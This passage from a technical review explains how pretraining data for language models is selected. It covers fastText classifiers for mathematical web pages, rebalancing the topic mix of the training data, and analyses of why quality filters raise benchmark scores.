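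Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. Before the extra training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 24.5% on MMLU, which is no better than chance. Training on 150 billion tokens of mathematics raised this to 32.3%, and raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 28.1% to 32.5%. Training on 400 billion tokens of general text instead had hardly any effect (25.9% and 27.7%), so extra training alone does not explain the gain. But MMLU includes mathematics and science questions, and the model's score on those also rose, so at least part of the MMLU increase reflects better mathematics.

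Training on mathematics alone also made the model worse at programming. After Shao and colleagues trained the small model on code, it solved 40.0% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but only 17.0% after a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Mixing the code and mathematics in one stage kept the score at 39.4%, though the model did somewhat worse on mathematics without tools than it did with separate stages.

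MathPile's poor result shows that being about mathematics isn't enough to make a text useful. More than 85% of that collection comes from arXiv, an archive of research papers. Shao and colleagues also trained a model on 28 billion tokens of arXiv papers alone, and its GSM8K score rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%. They warn that papers might still help a larger model, or help in combination with other text. Research papers seldom work through elementary problems step by step, as these benchmarks require, but forums and teaching sites often do.

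### When the test resembles the training examples

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, followed the same recipe on 99 Common Crawl releases and found two faults in their first classifier. They had trained it on a million pages from OpenWebMath and the general web, and its F1 was easily over 90% on 20,000 more pages of the same kind. On a second test, which they built from arXiv papers, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and textbooks, its average F1 was 81.8%. The first test had measured how well it recognised more pages like those in OpenWebMath, but the classifier was meant to find pages that OpenWebMath lacked.

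Much of the fix was simple text preparation, which fastText leaves to the user. Zhou and colleagues converted all text to lower case and standardised digits, special characters and spacing. Together with changes to the training, this raised the average F1 on the second test to 98.8%. The improvement is large, but it was measured on tidy, curated sources, so it doesn't show how many unrelated pages the classifier would select from a crawl in which mathematics is rare.

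The second fault appeared when they moved to the full archive. They had developed the classifier on a single release, and it was less accurate on the others, probably because the web's text had changed over the years. For a second round of filtering, they sampled evenly across all releases from the pages that had passed the first round, and had a large language model grade each page from 0 to 5 for mathematical content. The pages it judged mathematical became the new positive examples. They also added step-by-step solutions, which brought the training set to two million documents.

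To see which change mattered, they ranked the pages from 2024 with different versions of the classifier, kept the top 10% from each ranking and trained a small model on 5 billion tokens of those pages. Sampling evenly across the releases helped slightly, and adding the worked solutions helped a great deal. The worked solutions probably made the classifier select partly for quality as well as topic, by favouring pages that explain how to solve a problem over pages that merely concern mathematics. This would help because the benchmarks consist largely of problems to solve.

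The age of the pages also mattered. In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues filtered each year's mathematical pages with a classifier for educational value and trained a small model on what remained. Models trained on pages from 2014 averaged 18.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.9% for those trained on pages from 2024. The researchers therefore set a stricter threshold for the older years.

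The web part of MegaMath contains 263.9 billion tokens, all in English. That is more than twice the size of DeepSeek's collection, which also covered other languages. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different tokenizers and different rules for removing duplicates, but it suggests that DeepSeek's four rounds did not find all the mathematics on the web. MegaMath also kept weaker pages, and models improved when Zhou and colleagues trained them on only the highest-scoring 75% or 50% of the collection.

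### Pooling other people's selections

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues at NVIDIA first tried a light classifier, then abandoned it. They say mathematics is so rare in Common Crawl that it is hard to label enough of it by hand to show where a classifier fails. The classifier also has to run on every document, so it cannot be much slower than fastText working on roughly extracted text. Under these conditions, they argue, any attempt to raise recall drastically lowers precision.

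This is the base-rate problem again, and they are right about a fixed classifier. But there may be a good way to improve the classifier itself. DeepSeek's rounds and MegaMath's retraining both changed the examples, which can raise recall without lowering precision. DeepSeek's staff labelled site addresses, and Zhou and colleagues used a language model to grade pages that had already passed a first filter, among which mathematics was no longer rare. Neither project labelled a random sample of the web by hand.

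*Nemotron-CC-Math* instead reuses pages that others have found. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues pooled the web addresses in four open collections: OpenWebMath, MegaMath, InfiMM-WebMath and FineMath. They fetched the original HTML from 98 Common Crawl releases, which gave them 229.5 million pages. Lynx, a text-only web browser, turned each page into plain text with its equations and code intact. A language model with 14 billion parameters then removed menus and other clutter and rewrote the equations in standard LaTeX. The team scored the resulting pages with FineMath's quality classifier. Pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 contained 133 billion tokens, and those that scored at least 4 contained 52 billion.

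The datasets were tested in midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-value text. Each run continued training the same partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 30% mathematics, drawn from one dataset at a time. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained with the 52-billion-token set scored 40.6% on MATH, against 35.8% with the best part of FineMath and 29.2% with OpenWebMath. On GSM8K it scored 76.3%, against 76.0% with FineMath. In runs of 300 billion tokens with the larger sets, the gap on MATH widened to 44.2% against 34.6% for the next-best dataset.

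In those longer runs, finding more pages did not always produce a better model. The full web part of MegaMath was by far the largest of the four datasets but had the lowest MATH score, 31.6%. OpenWebMath, with about one eighteenth as many tokens, scored 34.2%. MegaMath did beat OpenWebMath on GSM8K, by 78.2% to 76.4%.

These results are weak evidence that light classifiers find pages poorly, because the new dataset also has better text extraction, a language-model clean-up and a quality filter. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had another language model judge 100 pages that appeared in several of the datasets. It gave their versions 2.55 out of 3 for preserving the mathematics, against 2.31 for FineMath and 1.85 for MegaMath. Since the pages were the same, that difference comes entirely from processing. Processing also mattered for Zhou and colleagues, whose average score on their five core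 benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 23.8% when they converted equations to LaTeX before extracting the text.

Pooling collections still relies on light classifiers. FastText selected the pages in both OpenWebMath and MegaMath, so *Nemotron-CC-Math* depends on the method that its developers rejected for their own search. Combining four collections recovers pages that only one of them found, but not pages that all four missed. It also works only if several groups have already searched for the topic, as they have for mathematics and few other subjects.

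The 100 largest sites in the finished dataset hold 43% of its documents, so a person can find much of the mathematics by checking a hundred sites. The other 57% are spread over about 980,000 sites, with an average of fewer than 60 documents each, so the developer has to rely on the words on the page to find them.

### The same method in other subjects

Few subjects have a marker like LaTeX that labels pages automatically, so developers need another source of positive examples. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens and a classifier for pages about programming. The classifier's positive examples were 500,000 pages of documentation from sites that distribute software packages, and its negative examples were 500,000 random web pages. The developers trained it in a single round, though they note that further rounds have improved such classifiers for mathematics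 and code.

For *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wanted questions and answers from many disciplines, including science and engineering. They collected 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and trained fastText to distinguish them from 100,000 random pages. The first search returned 100 billion tokens, from which they listed about 600,000 sites. They then used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to select about 50,000 sites likely to contain questions with answers. This step replaced the hand-labelling in DeepSeek's method, but it classified whole sites instead of addresses within them.

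They then discarded the pages from the first search and used the list of sites to train a new classifier. The positive examples were pages from the chosen sites, and the negative examples included random pages and pages from the rejected sites. Random pages are mostly easy to tell from exam questions, but the first classifier had often selected the pages from rejected sites by mistake. Training on those pages should lower the false-positive rate, which matters most when the topic is rare. The second search returned 40 billion tokens, and GPT-4 then reviewed the sites again, leaving 18 million documents.

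Even then, only about 30% of the documents contained a question with its answer, and early training on the raw pages brought limited gains. Yue and colleagues used language models to extract the questions and answers, tidy them up and add missing explanations, which produced 10 million pairs. Training on these pairs raised the score of Mistral 7B, an open model, from 11.2% to 36.7% on MATH and from 36.2% to 68.4% on GSM8K. The extraction and rewriting probably account for most of the improvement, although both would have been too expensive to run on an unfiltered crawl.

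Climate science pages are harder to find because the subject runs from atmospheric physics to economics and policy. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe Fuxi-Climate, a model from Fudan University in Shanghai, in *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science*. They trained fastText on assessment reports and policy documents from international organisations such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and used it to select climate text from web pages and scanned documents. Like DeepSeek, they then looked for sites that appeared often in the selection and took more pages from them. They added academic papers, patents, books and the reports themselves, for a total of 78 billion tokens.

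A classifier trained on official reports may learn their style along with their subject. It would probably rank a ministry's press release above a farmer's account of changing rainfall. Such a bias is hard to detect from Shi and colleagues' results because they didn't train a model on the web pages alone. On their own climate benchmark, further pretraining on the whole collection brought moderate gains, and combining it with training on 19,110 expert-checked questions and answers brought the largest gains. During this pretraining, they also mixed in code, encyclopedic text and mathematics, including OpenWebMath, to preserve the model's general abilities.

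## What changes when the whole training mix is rebalanced by topic?

Rebalancing a training mix by topic changes the share of every subject at once, whereas a search for one subject adds pages to a dataset. Because the shares add up to 100%, raising one means lowering others. To rebalance the mix, a developer needs a topic label for every page and some way of choosing the shares.

### Labelling every page

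In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) present WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health, politics and games, and 24 formats, such as news articles, product pages and tutorials. A cooking recipe has the topic "food and dining" and the format "tutorial". The topic and format labels are nearly independent of each other. Wettig and colleagues also tried a clustering algorithm that groups similar pages without predefined labels, but its groups mostly followed topic and missed format.

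Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, could assign these labels, but running it on a whole crawl would take far too much computation. Wettig and colleagues therefore trained a transformer with 140 million parameters to reproduce its labels. On pages where Llama was at least 75% confident, the smaller model assigned the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8%. They then used the smaller model to label a cleaned Common Crawl dataset of 200 billion tokens. Science and technology made up 4.1% of the text, about half as much as entertainment.

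For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced the transformer with fastText to save time, and labelled only topics. About a third of the pages their classifier labelled as science, mathematics and technology belonged to another topic, so raising the share of that label also adds a good deal of text on other topics. Neither this classifier nor the quality classifier determined how much of each topic to use.

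Some developers set each topic's share by judgement. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a 40-billion-parameter model for business use from YuanLab.ai. The company trained a fastText classifier to recognise subjects such as advertising, healthcare and law, and ran it on samples of open web datasets. Most of the text was advertisements or lifestyle, entertainment and sports news. The company cut the advertising and the news it considered low-value, and raised the shares of science, technology, finance, law, manufacturing and healthcare.

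The finished model scored 64.5% on a set of tests that involve finding answers in documents, compared with 46.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. But YuanLab.ai also trained it specifically on such tasks and reports no version trained with the original topic shares, so these results can't show whether the rebalancing helped.

### Searching for the best shares

To choose the topic shares, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens from a different random mix of topics. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers in MMLU and in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday situation. They then fitted a set of decision trees to these results to predict how well untried mixes would do, and searched for the mix with the best predicted result. They repeated the procedure for formats. The 512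 runs took about 360 hours of H100 time, roughly as much as training two models of 1.4 billion parameters.

The two tests led to very different mixes:

| Share of the text | Original | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
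| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorials (format) | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |

HellaSwag takes many of its items from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, which probably explains the tutorials. The search could raise a topic to at most 6.5 times its original share, to avoid running out of pages. Science and technology reached 6.4 times in the MMLU mix, so its best share may be higher.

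The Olmo 3 mix came from a related method, which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Olmix*. They predict a model's error on each test with a formula. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the topics, then

error = c + e^(A₁p₁ + A₂p₂ + …)

The error is measured in bits per byte on the correct answer. The small models' results determine c and the A values for each test. If one percentage point of the mix moves from sport to science, the exponent changes by 0.01 × (A for science − A for sport), so the effect of increasing a topic's share depends on which topic's share shrinks. Chen and colleagues recommend at least three small models per topic, such as 75 for 24 topics.

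This approach works only if small models rank the mixes in the same order as large ones. To check, Chen and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same mixes. The correlation with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models was 0.90 for models with 30 million parameters and 0.73 for models with 1 million, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The predictions were still noisy. The mix with the best predicted score produced a worse 1-billion-parameter model than a mix that stayed closer to the original shares. Both groups of researchers say their findings need checking at larger scales.

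### Which scores rise and which fall

Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens from each mix and tested them on nine benchmarks. Two of these, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and PIQA (physical common sense), help show what the rebalancing did.

| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 30.3% | 57.5% | 62.2% | 71.3% | 51.6% |
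| Topics set for MMLU | 32.3% | 52.7% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 52.1% |
| Topics set for HellaSwag | 30.1% | 60.1% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 51.2% |
| Topics set for both | 31.4% | 56.2% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Topics and formats set for both | 32.7% | 60.1% | 69.7% | 73.4% | 54.6% |

The MMLU mix raised the ARC-Easy score by 8 points, although the search had not used that test. It also lowered the HellaSwag score by almost 5 points and the PIQA score by almost 3. It had nearly eliminated sport and cut home and hobbies by four fifths, so the training data contained far less text about everyday activities. The HellaSwag mix had roughly the opposite effect, and scores averaged slightly lower over the nine tests than with the original topic shares.

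These results link test scores to whole mixes and are weaker evidence about any single topic. Every mix changed the shares of all 24 topics at once, so the lower HellaSwag score could come from having less text about sport, less about hobbies, or some other change. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to cut one topic at a time and replace it with a proportional sample of the rest. Wettig and colleagues also report only one score for each mix, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

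The topic mix chosen to improve both tests still lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.3 points. Choosing the mix of formats as well raised the score to 60.1%, probably because the model could then train on more tutorials without training on less science. Wettig and colleagues combined the two mixes by multiplying each topic's share by each format's share. If science were 25% of the mix and tutorials 20%, science tutorials would make up 5%. Where the corpus had too few pages of some combination, they used all of those pages and added more of everything else.

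### The topic mix inside a quality filter

A quality filter changes the topic mix even though it uses no topic labels. Wettig and colleagues applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to their corpus and kept the highest-scoring pages. The share of science and technology rose from 4.1% to 15.8%, while entertainment fell from 8.1% to 1.6%. DataComp-LM's fastText filter changed the topics less, doubling the share of science and technology and slightly raising that of entertainment. It also selected many more comment sections and stories.

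They estimated how much of each filter's benefit came from these shifts by counting the topics and formats in its selection and then drawing random pages in the same proportions. For FineWeb-Edu, the random pages produced 84% of the filter's gain in average score and 73% of its gain on MMLU. For the DataComp-LM filter, the figures were 35% and 56%. FineWeb-Edu's benefit may therefore come mostly from its choice of topics and formats, whereas the DataComp-LM filter's benefit seems to depend more on which pages it picks within each topic and format.

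The percentages look more exact than they are. FineWeb-Edu's average gain was only 2.6 points, and the random pages recovered 2.2 of them. If the 2.2 were off by half a point, the recovered share could be as low as 65% or as high as 104%.

A developer can also fix the topic and format shares first, then take the highest-scoring pages within each group. This raised the average score from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DataComp-LM's filter. MMLU scores barely changed with either filter. Much of the improvement came on HellaSwag, where FineWeb-Edu alone had scored below the unfiltered corpus. Setting the shares corrected this, raising its HellaSwag score from 56.0% to 62.5%.

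IBM Research used topic labels to prevent another unwanted shift. One of the filters in *GneissWeb* removes text that is hard to read. It adds the number of words to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides the sum by the number of sentences, so a 30-word sentence with 12 such short words scores 42. A higher score means harder text. Pages on science, education, technology and health tend to score higher because their readers need more education, so a single threshold would remove too many good ones. IBM used its fastText subject classifiers to give each of the four subjects its own threshold.

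The complete GneissWeb recipe raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 2.73 points over FineWeb, the dataset it started from. The recipe also removes duplicates and uses two quality classifiers, so topic-specific thresholds may account for only a small part of that gain.

### How Olmo 3 combined topic and quality

Ettinger and colleagues set the topic shares using small models and chose pages within each topic by their quality scores. They ran the first search for topic shares on the DataComp-LM dataset because their own web data was not ready, and they expected the results to apply to that data too. The search greatly increased the shares of science, mathematics and technology and of software development. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix did better than one trained on the original shares by an average of 0.056 bits per byte. It did worse on 13 of the 54 tests, but never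 by more than 0.035 bits per byte.

A long training run limits how far a topic's share can rise. If a topic has N tokens, the run uses R tokens in total and the developer allows k copies of each page, then the topic's share can be at most

k × N / R

A topic with 100 billion available tokens, each used at most four times, can fill at most 6.7% of a 6-trillion-token run. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit from two copies to unlimited copies, the best share for software development kept rising while the best share for literature fell. Literature had evidently received a larger share under the strict limit because the text on more useful topics had run out. A large share in a finished mix is therefore weak evidence that a topic is valuable.

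Once the search has fixed a topic's total, Ettinger and colleagues decide how often to repeat pages of each quality. Let x be a page's quality rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The number of copies is zero below x = 0.4, and above that it is

copies = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4))

They choose C, p and λ so that the curve yields the right number of tokens within the limit of seven copies. Suppose a topic has 200 billion tokens and the mix requires 300 billion. The whole topic must then average 1.5 copies, and since the worst 40% has been removed, the remaining pages must average 2.5 copies each.

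In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, setting topic shares alone gave better results than repeating high-quality pages alone on general questions (1.005 against 1.022 bits per byte, where lower is better) and mathematics (0.778 against 0.821), but worse results on code (0.872 against 0.809). Combining the two steps beat either one alone on general questions (0.993), mathematics (0.758) and code (0.783).

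### What carries over between subjects

Ettinger and colleagues also searched for mixes that each suited one kind of test. The figures below are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Mix | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Set for general questions | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Set for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Set for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
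| Final Olmo 3 mix | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Every mix improved on the original shares in all three areas. The mathematics mix improved code results 86% as much as the code mix did, and the code mix improved mathematics results 75% as much as the mathematics mix did. This large overlap doesn't prove that training on mathematics teaches a model to program, because all three mixes may have cut the same unhelpful text or increased the share of topics that contain both subjects.

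The final mix did worse on general questions than any of the three specialised mixes. Ettinger and colleagues attribute its slightly worse scores to trade-offs between objectives. But the mathematics mix also beat it on mathematics and was only 0.008 behind on code, so trade-offs may not be the whole explanation. The developers built the final mix in stages and fixed the ratio of web text to code at one of them, which may also have lowered its scores.

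Topics can also substitute for one another. When Chen and colleagues added a large collection of code to a web dataset, the best share for web pages about software development changed sharply, while the best shares for the other topics hardly changed relative to one another. Shares chosen for web text alone may therefore be wrong once the developer adds other sources.

Training on specialised text can also reduce a model's general knowledge. In midtraining experiments for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued training a model on equal parts web text and specialised text. With about 19 billion tokens of rewritten Python code, its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 21.5% to 35.1%, but its MMLU score fell from 56.6% to 54.3%.

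The mathematics results suggest that the loss depends on how narrow the text is. A synthetic set of only 240 million tokens, which imitated problems in the MATH benchmark, raised the MATH score by about 5 points and lowered MMLU by about 0.7. About 6.9 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from FineMath raised MATH by about 8 points and left MMLU almost unchanged. Mathematics raised MMLU considerably in DeepSeek's experiments, but that model started at chance and had much more room to improve.

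The losses from cutting a topic are harder to measure than the gains from increasing a topic's share. Chen and colleagues found better mixes when they left whole topics out of the training data for some of their small models, and they suggest that the best mix may exclude topics such as adult content. Their 52 tests cover mathematics, code and question answering. A model that had read almost nothing about fashion or travel could do well on nearly all of them, so removing those topics would look like an improvement in the search.

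## Why does a quality filter raise benchmark scores?

To test whether quality filters raise benchmark scores, *DataComp-LM* varied only the training data. All models of a given size had the same architecture and settings and trained on the same number of tokens, so any difference between their scores had to come from the text or chance.

### One recipe, seven filters

The researchers began with crawled pages that they had already cleaned with rules. They applied seven filters to these pages, one at a time, and trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens from each selection. They judged the models by CORE, an average over 22 tests that puts chance at 0 and a perfect result at 100:

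score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a test with four options, a score of 27.5 means that the model answered 45.6% of the questions correctly.

| Filter | What it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | pages that resemble instruction-style answers | 30.2 |
| Top-k average logits | pages whose words a language model finds plausible | 29.2 |
| Perplexity | pages that a language model predicts well | 29.0 |
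| Prompted language model | pages that a language model judges useful for training | 28.6 |
| None | everything | 27.5 |
| Classifier on embeddings | pages that score high on a linear classifier of their meaning | 27.2 |
| Semantic deduplication | fewer pages with nearly the same meaning | 27.1 |
| PageRank | pages that other pages tend to link to | 26.1 |

Three of the filters did worse than no filter. The fastText filter raised CORE by a modest 2.7 points, or about two more correct answers per hundred questions on a four-option test.

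The result is stronger evidence about this particular filter than about fastText classifiers in general. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, point out that its developers chose the positive examples by repeatedly testing candidate collections against benchmarks. In the later tests by Marin and by Messmer and colleagues, the best transformer-based filters beat fastText.

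### What the positive examples change

*DataComp-LM* also compared positive sets, using 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens. Each filter was a fastText classifier that kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-style answers | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| A mix like the one used for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
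| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The instruction-style answers came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers written mostly by GPT-4, and ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. Choosing them over OpenWebText2 raised the CORE score by 6.3 points. That is more than the gap between the best and worst of the seven filters, although the two experiments used models of different sizes.

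The ranking needs explaining, because few people would call a Reddit thread better written or more reliable than an encyclopedia. It also depends on how the models are judged. In *Quality Classifier Comparison*, Marin trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the top 20% of a sample of FineWeb, using a different positive set for each filter. The model whose filter used Stack Exchange predicted held-out text best, and the one that used Wikipedia came close behind. Wikipedia therefore looks like a good positive set for training models to predict text, though a poor one for training them to answer test questions.

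The usual account of quality filtering does not explain this difference. It says that developers would like to train on the positive set itself, but the set is far too small, so they use a classifier to find more text like it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Data-Quality Illusion* that the classifier does something else. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

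### The score is a ratio

Let p₊(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the positive set, and p_w(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. A developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of pages from each. If someone picks one of these training pages at random and it turns out to be x, the probability that it came from the positive set is

score(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p_w(x))

A perfect classifier would output exactly this number. Dividing the top and bottom by p_w(x), and writing r(x) for the ratio p₊(x) / p_w(x), gives

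score(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

The score rises with r, so ranking pages by score puts them in the same order as ranking them by r. (In fastText's formula, the average contribution m takes the place of the logarithm of r.) A page can have a high r because it is common in the positive set or because it is rare on the web.

Suppose that there are only four kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of positive set | Share of web | Ratio r | Score |
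|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 |
| Discussion | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| News | 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Advertising | 5% | 44% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Discussion is the most common content in the positive set, but worked answers rank first because the web has so few of them. A developer who keeps the top 1% of the web gets only worked answers and none of the kinds of page that make up the other 70% of the positive set. Keeping the top 26% brings in all the discussion pages, which then make up 96% of the selection, so this larger selection doesn't look much like the positive set either.

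The general rule follows from the same definitions. If the developer keeps a fraction k of the web, namely the pages whose ratio is at least some cut-off τ, then each kept page becomes 1/k times as common as it was on the web. Since p_w(x) equals p₊(x) / r(x),

p_selected(x) = w(x) × p₊(x), where w(x) = 1 / (k × r(x)) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The selection is thus a reweighted copy of the positive set. Pages below the cut-off get a weight of zero, even if they are common in the positive set. Above the cut-off, the pages with the smallest ratios get the largest weights, which is why discussion far outweighs worked answers when k is 26%. As the filter gets stricter, it keeps less of the positive set, and the pages that remain are increasingly those least like the ordinary web.

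### Worse at predicting the text it imitates

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this on RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. Like fastText with two labels, their classifier was a logistic regression, but its inputs were 384-number embeddings from sBert, a small transformer. They built filters from several sets of positive examples, varied the fraction of pages kept, and trained models of 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens each. They always kept enough pages to avoid repeating any text.

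Stricter filters generally gave better scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, but when OpenWebMath was the positive set, the score dipped once the selection became very narrow.

The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the positive set itself. If a model learned its training selection perfectly, its average loss on the positive set would be

loss = H(positive set) + KL(positive set ‖ selection)

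The first term, the entropy of the positive set, is the same for every filter. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the selection differs from the positive set and is zero only if the two match. A filter that selects more and more of the right kind of text should lower this loss at every step.

Mild filtering lowered the loss on the positive set, the text that defined "quality" for the filter, but strict filtering raised it again. With two of the positive sets, OpenOrca (answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and KnowledgePile (scientific blogs and papers), models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the positive set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl, even though they were better at science questions.

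Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile by classifier score and divided it into tenths. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. Averaging all ten produced the U-shaped loss curve. The classifier had in effect filtered its own positive set, and the model learned the part it kept.

The higher-scoring tenths of KnowledgePile happened to lie closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth raised its ARC-Easy score, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from all of KnowledgePile did not. With ARC-Easy itself as the positive set, the U-shaped curve disappeared, and stricter filtering improved both the loss and the score.

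### Imitating the positive set more faithfully

A developer who wants text like the positive set can use importance sampling, which is meant to make w(x) equal 1 for every page. In the example with four kinds of page, it would draw 50% discussion, 30% worked answers, 15% news and 5% advertising from the web. Nait Saada and colleagues used a version called CRISP, which groups the crawl into clusters of similar pages and samples each cluster in proportion to its share of the positive set.

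When OpenOrca was the positive set, importance sampling gave lower loss on OpenOrca, but the classifier gave a better ARC-Easy score. When ARC-Easy was the positive set, importance sampling did better on both measures. So closely matching the positive set helps when that set is the target task, but the classifier's distortion can be an advantage when the set is only someone's idea of good text.

Nait Saada and colleagues report that filtered text can beat the positive set even when the positive set is large. No curated collection is large enough to test this directly, so they built a large positive set by training a classifier on OpenOrca and keeping the top 20% of the crawl. They then trained a second classifier on that set and kept its top 1%. A language model trained on the large positive set scored 50.1%, and one trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%.

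The numbers are clear, but the paper's interpretation goes further than they support. The experiment compares a loosely filtered web crawl, the "positive set", with a much more strictly filtered one. The paper's earlier results already showed that stricter filters raise scores, so this result may be weak evidence about how filtered web text would compare with a large supply of curated writing.

### Noise, quality and length

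The paper's final title attributes the benefit to removing bad pages. The weight formula partly supports this, because a page with a tiny ratio is usually spam or boilerplate. But which good pages the filter keeps must matter too. If removing bad pages explained the whole gain, most of it should come from the first cut, yet in most of the paper's runs the ARC-Easy score kept improving as the filter got stricter.

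They also ask whether the classifier's ranking deserves the name "quality", and propose a test. Call dataset A better conditioned than dataset B if

loss(trained on A, tested on B) ≤ loss(trained on B, tested on B)

In other words, a model learns more about B's text by training on A than by training on B. This would be impossible for a perfect learner, because the best training data for B is B itself. But real training is imperfect, and clean text may be easier to learn from. To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues scrambled the order of the tokens in a varying share of documents. Models trained on mixtures with fewer scrambled documents mostly did better on the more scrambled mixtures than models trained on those mixtures directly.

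The classifier's ranking showed no such pattern. Pages from the middle of the OpenOrca ranking made better training text than the bottom 30% or the top 5%, even for predicting pages from those same groups. The researchers suggest that the middle may be more diverse. The finding is evidence against a single scale of quality from bad to good, but not necessarily against filtering, since few developers want a model to predict low-scoring web pages well.

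OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on it gave shorter pages higher scores, even though length had nothing to do with quality. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this preference. It disappeared only when the negative examples were equally short. The classifier trained on KnowledgePile had no such preference.

FastText doesn't measure length directly, but it can learn words that are typical of short documents. Short pages also contain fewer n-grams, so their averages vary more, and they should be over-represented at both ends of the ranking, including the end the developer keeps.

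These experiments used small models, embeddings instead of fastText's word vectors, and mostly a single test. The algebra of the ratio holds for any good two-label classifier, but how much the ratio helps may well differ in a larger model.

### Matching the tests

If the surviving pages help because they resemble the tests, selecting for that resemblance directly should work even better. Mizrahi and colleagues tried this. They took the training questions of ten standard benchmarks, which are separate from the questions used for scoring, and compared their embeddings with those of 10 million web pages. For each question, they ranked all the pages by similarity, then assigned each page its best rank across all the questions. They trained fastText to recognise the top 10% of pages and ran it over the whole crawl. They also removed pages that overlapped with the test questions.

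Across more than 500 training runs, a model trained on DataComp-LM's selection needed 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same average score, and a model trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. Even the top-ranked matching pages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their nearest question, so they were not copies of the questions.

Specialisation may explain part of this result, since targeting the ten benchmarks reduced some of the models' broader ability. But when Mizrahi and colleagues targeted 39 other benchmarks and scored the models on the original ten, the models still matched or beat those trained on the usual filtered data. So at least part of what raises scores on these tests is common to many tests.

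Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found that a much cruder kind of resemblance also tracks scores. They ignored meaning and word order, and compared only how often each word occurs. If Q(w) is a word's share of the text in a benchmark and P(w) its share of the training data, the mismatch is

UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

where UCE stands for unigram cross-entropy and lower values mean a closer match. Suppose that "electron" makes up 1% of a test's words. If its share of the training data rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, that word's cost falls from 13.3 bits to 10, which lowers the UCE by 0.033.

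Kim and colleagues trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on three datasets: the DataComp-LM dataset, FineWeb-Edu and C4, an older set cleaned with rules alone. On all eight benchmarks they plotted, datasets with lower UCE gave higher scores. This held even on HellaSwag and PIQA, which ask about everyday activities. C4 beat both filtered datasets on those two tests, and its vocabulary was closer to theirs. The three datasets differ in many ways besides their words, so this shows at most an association.

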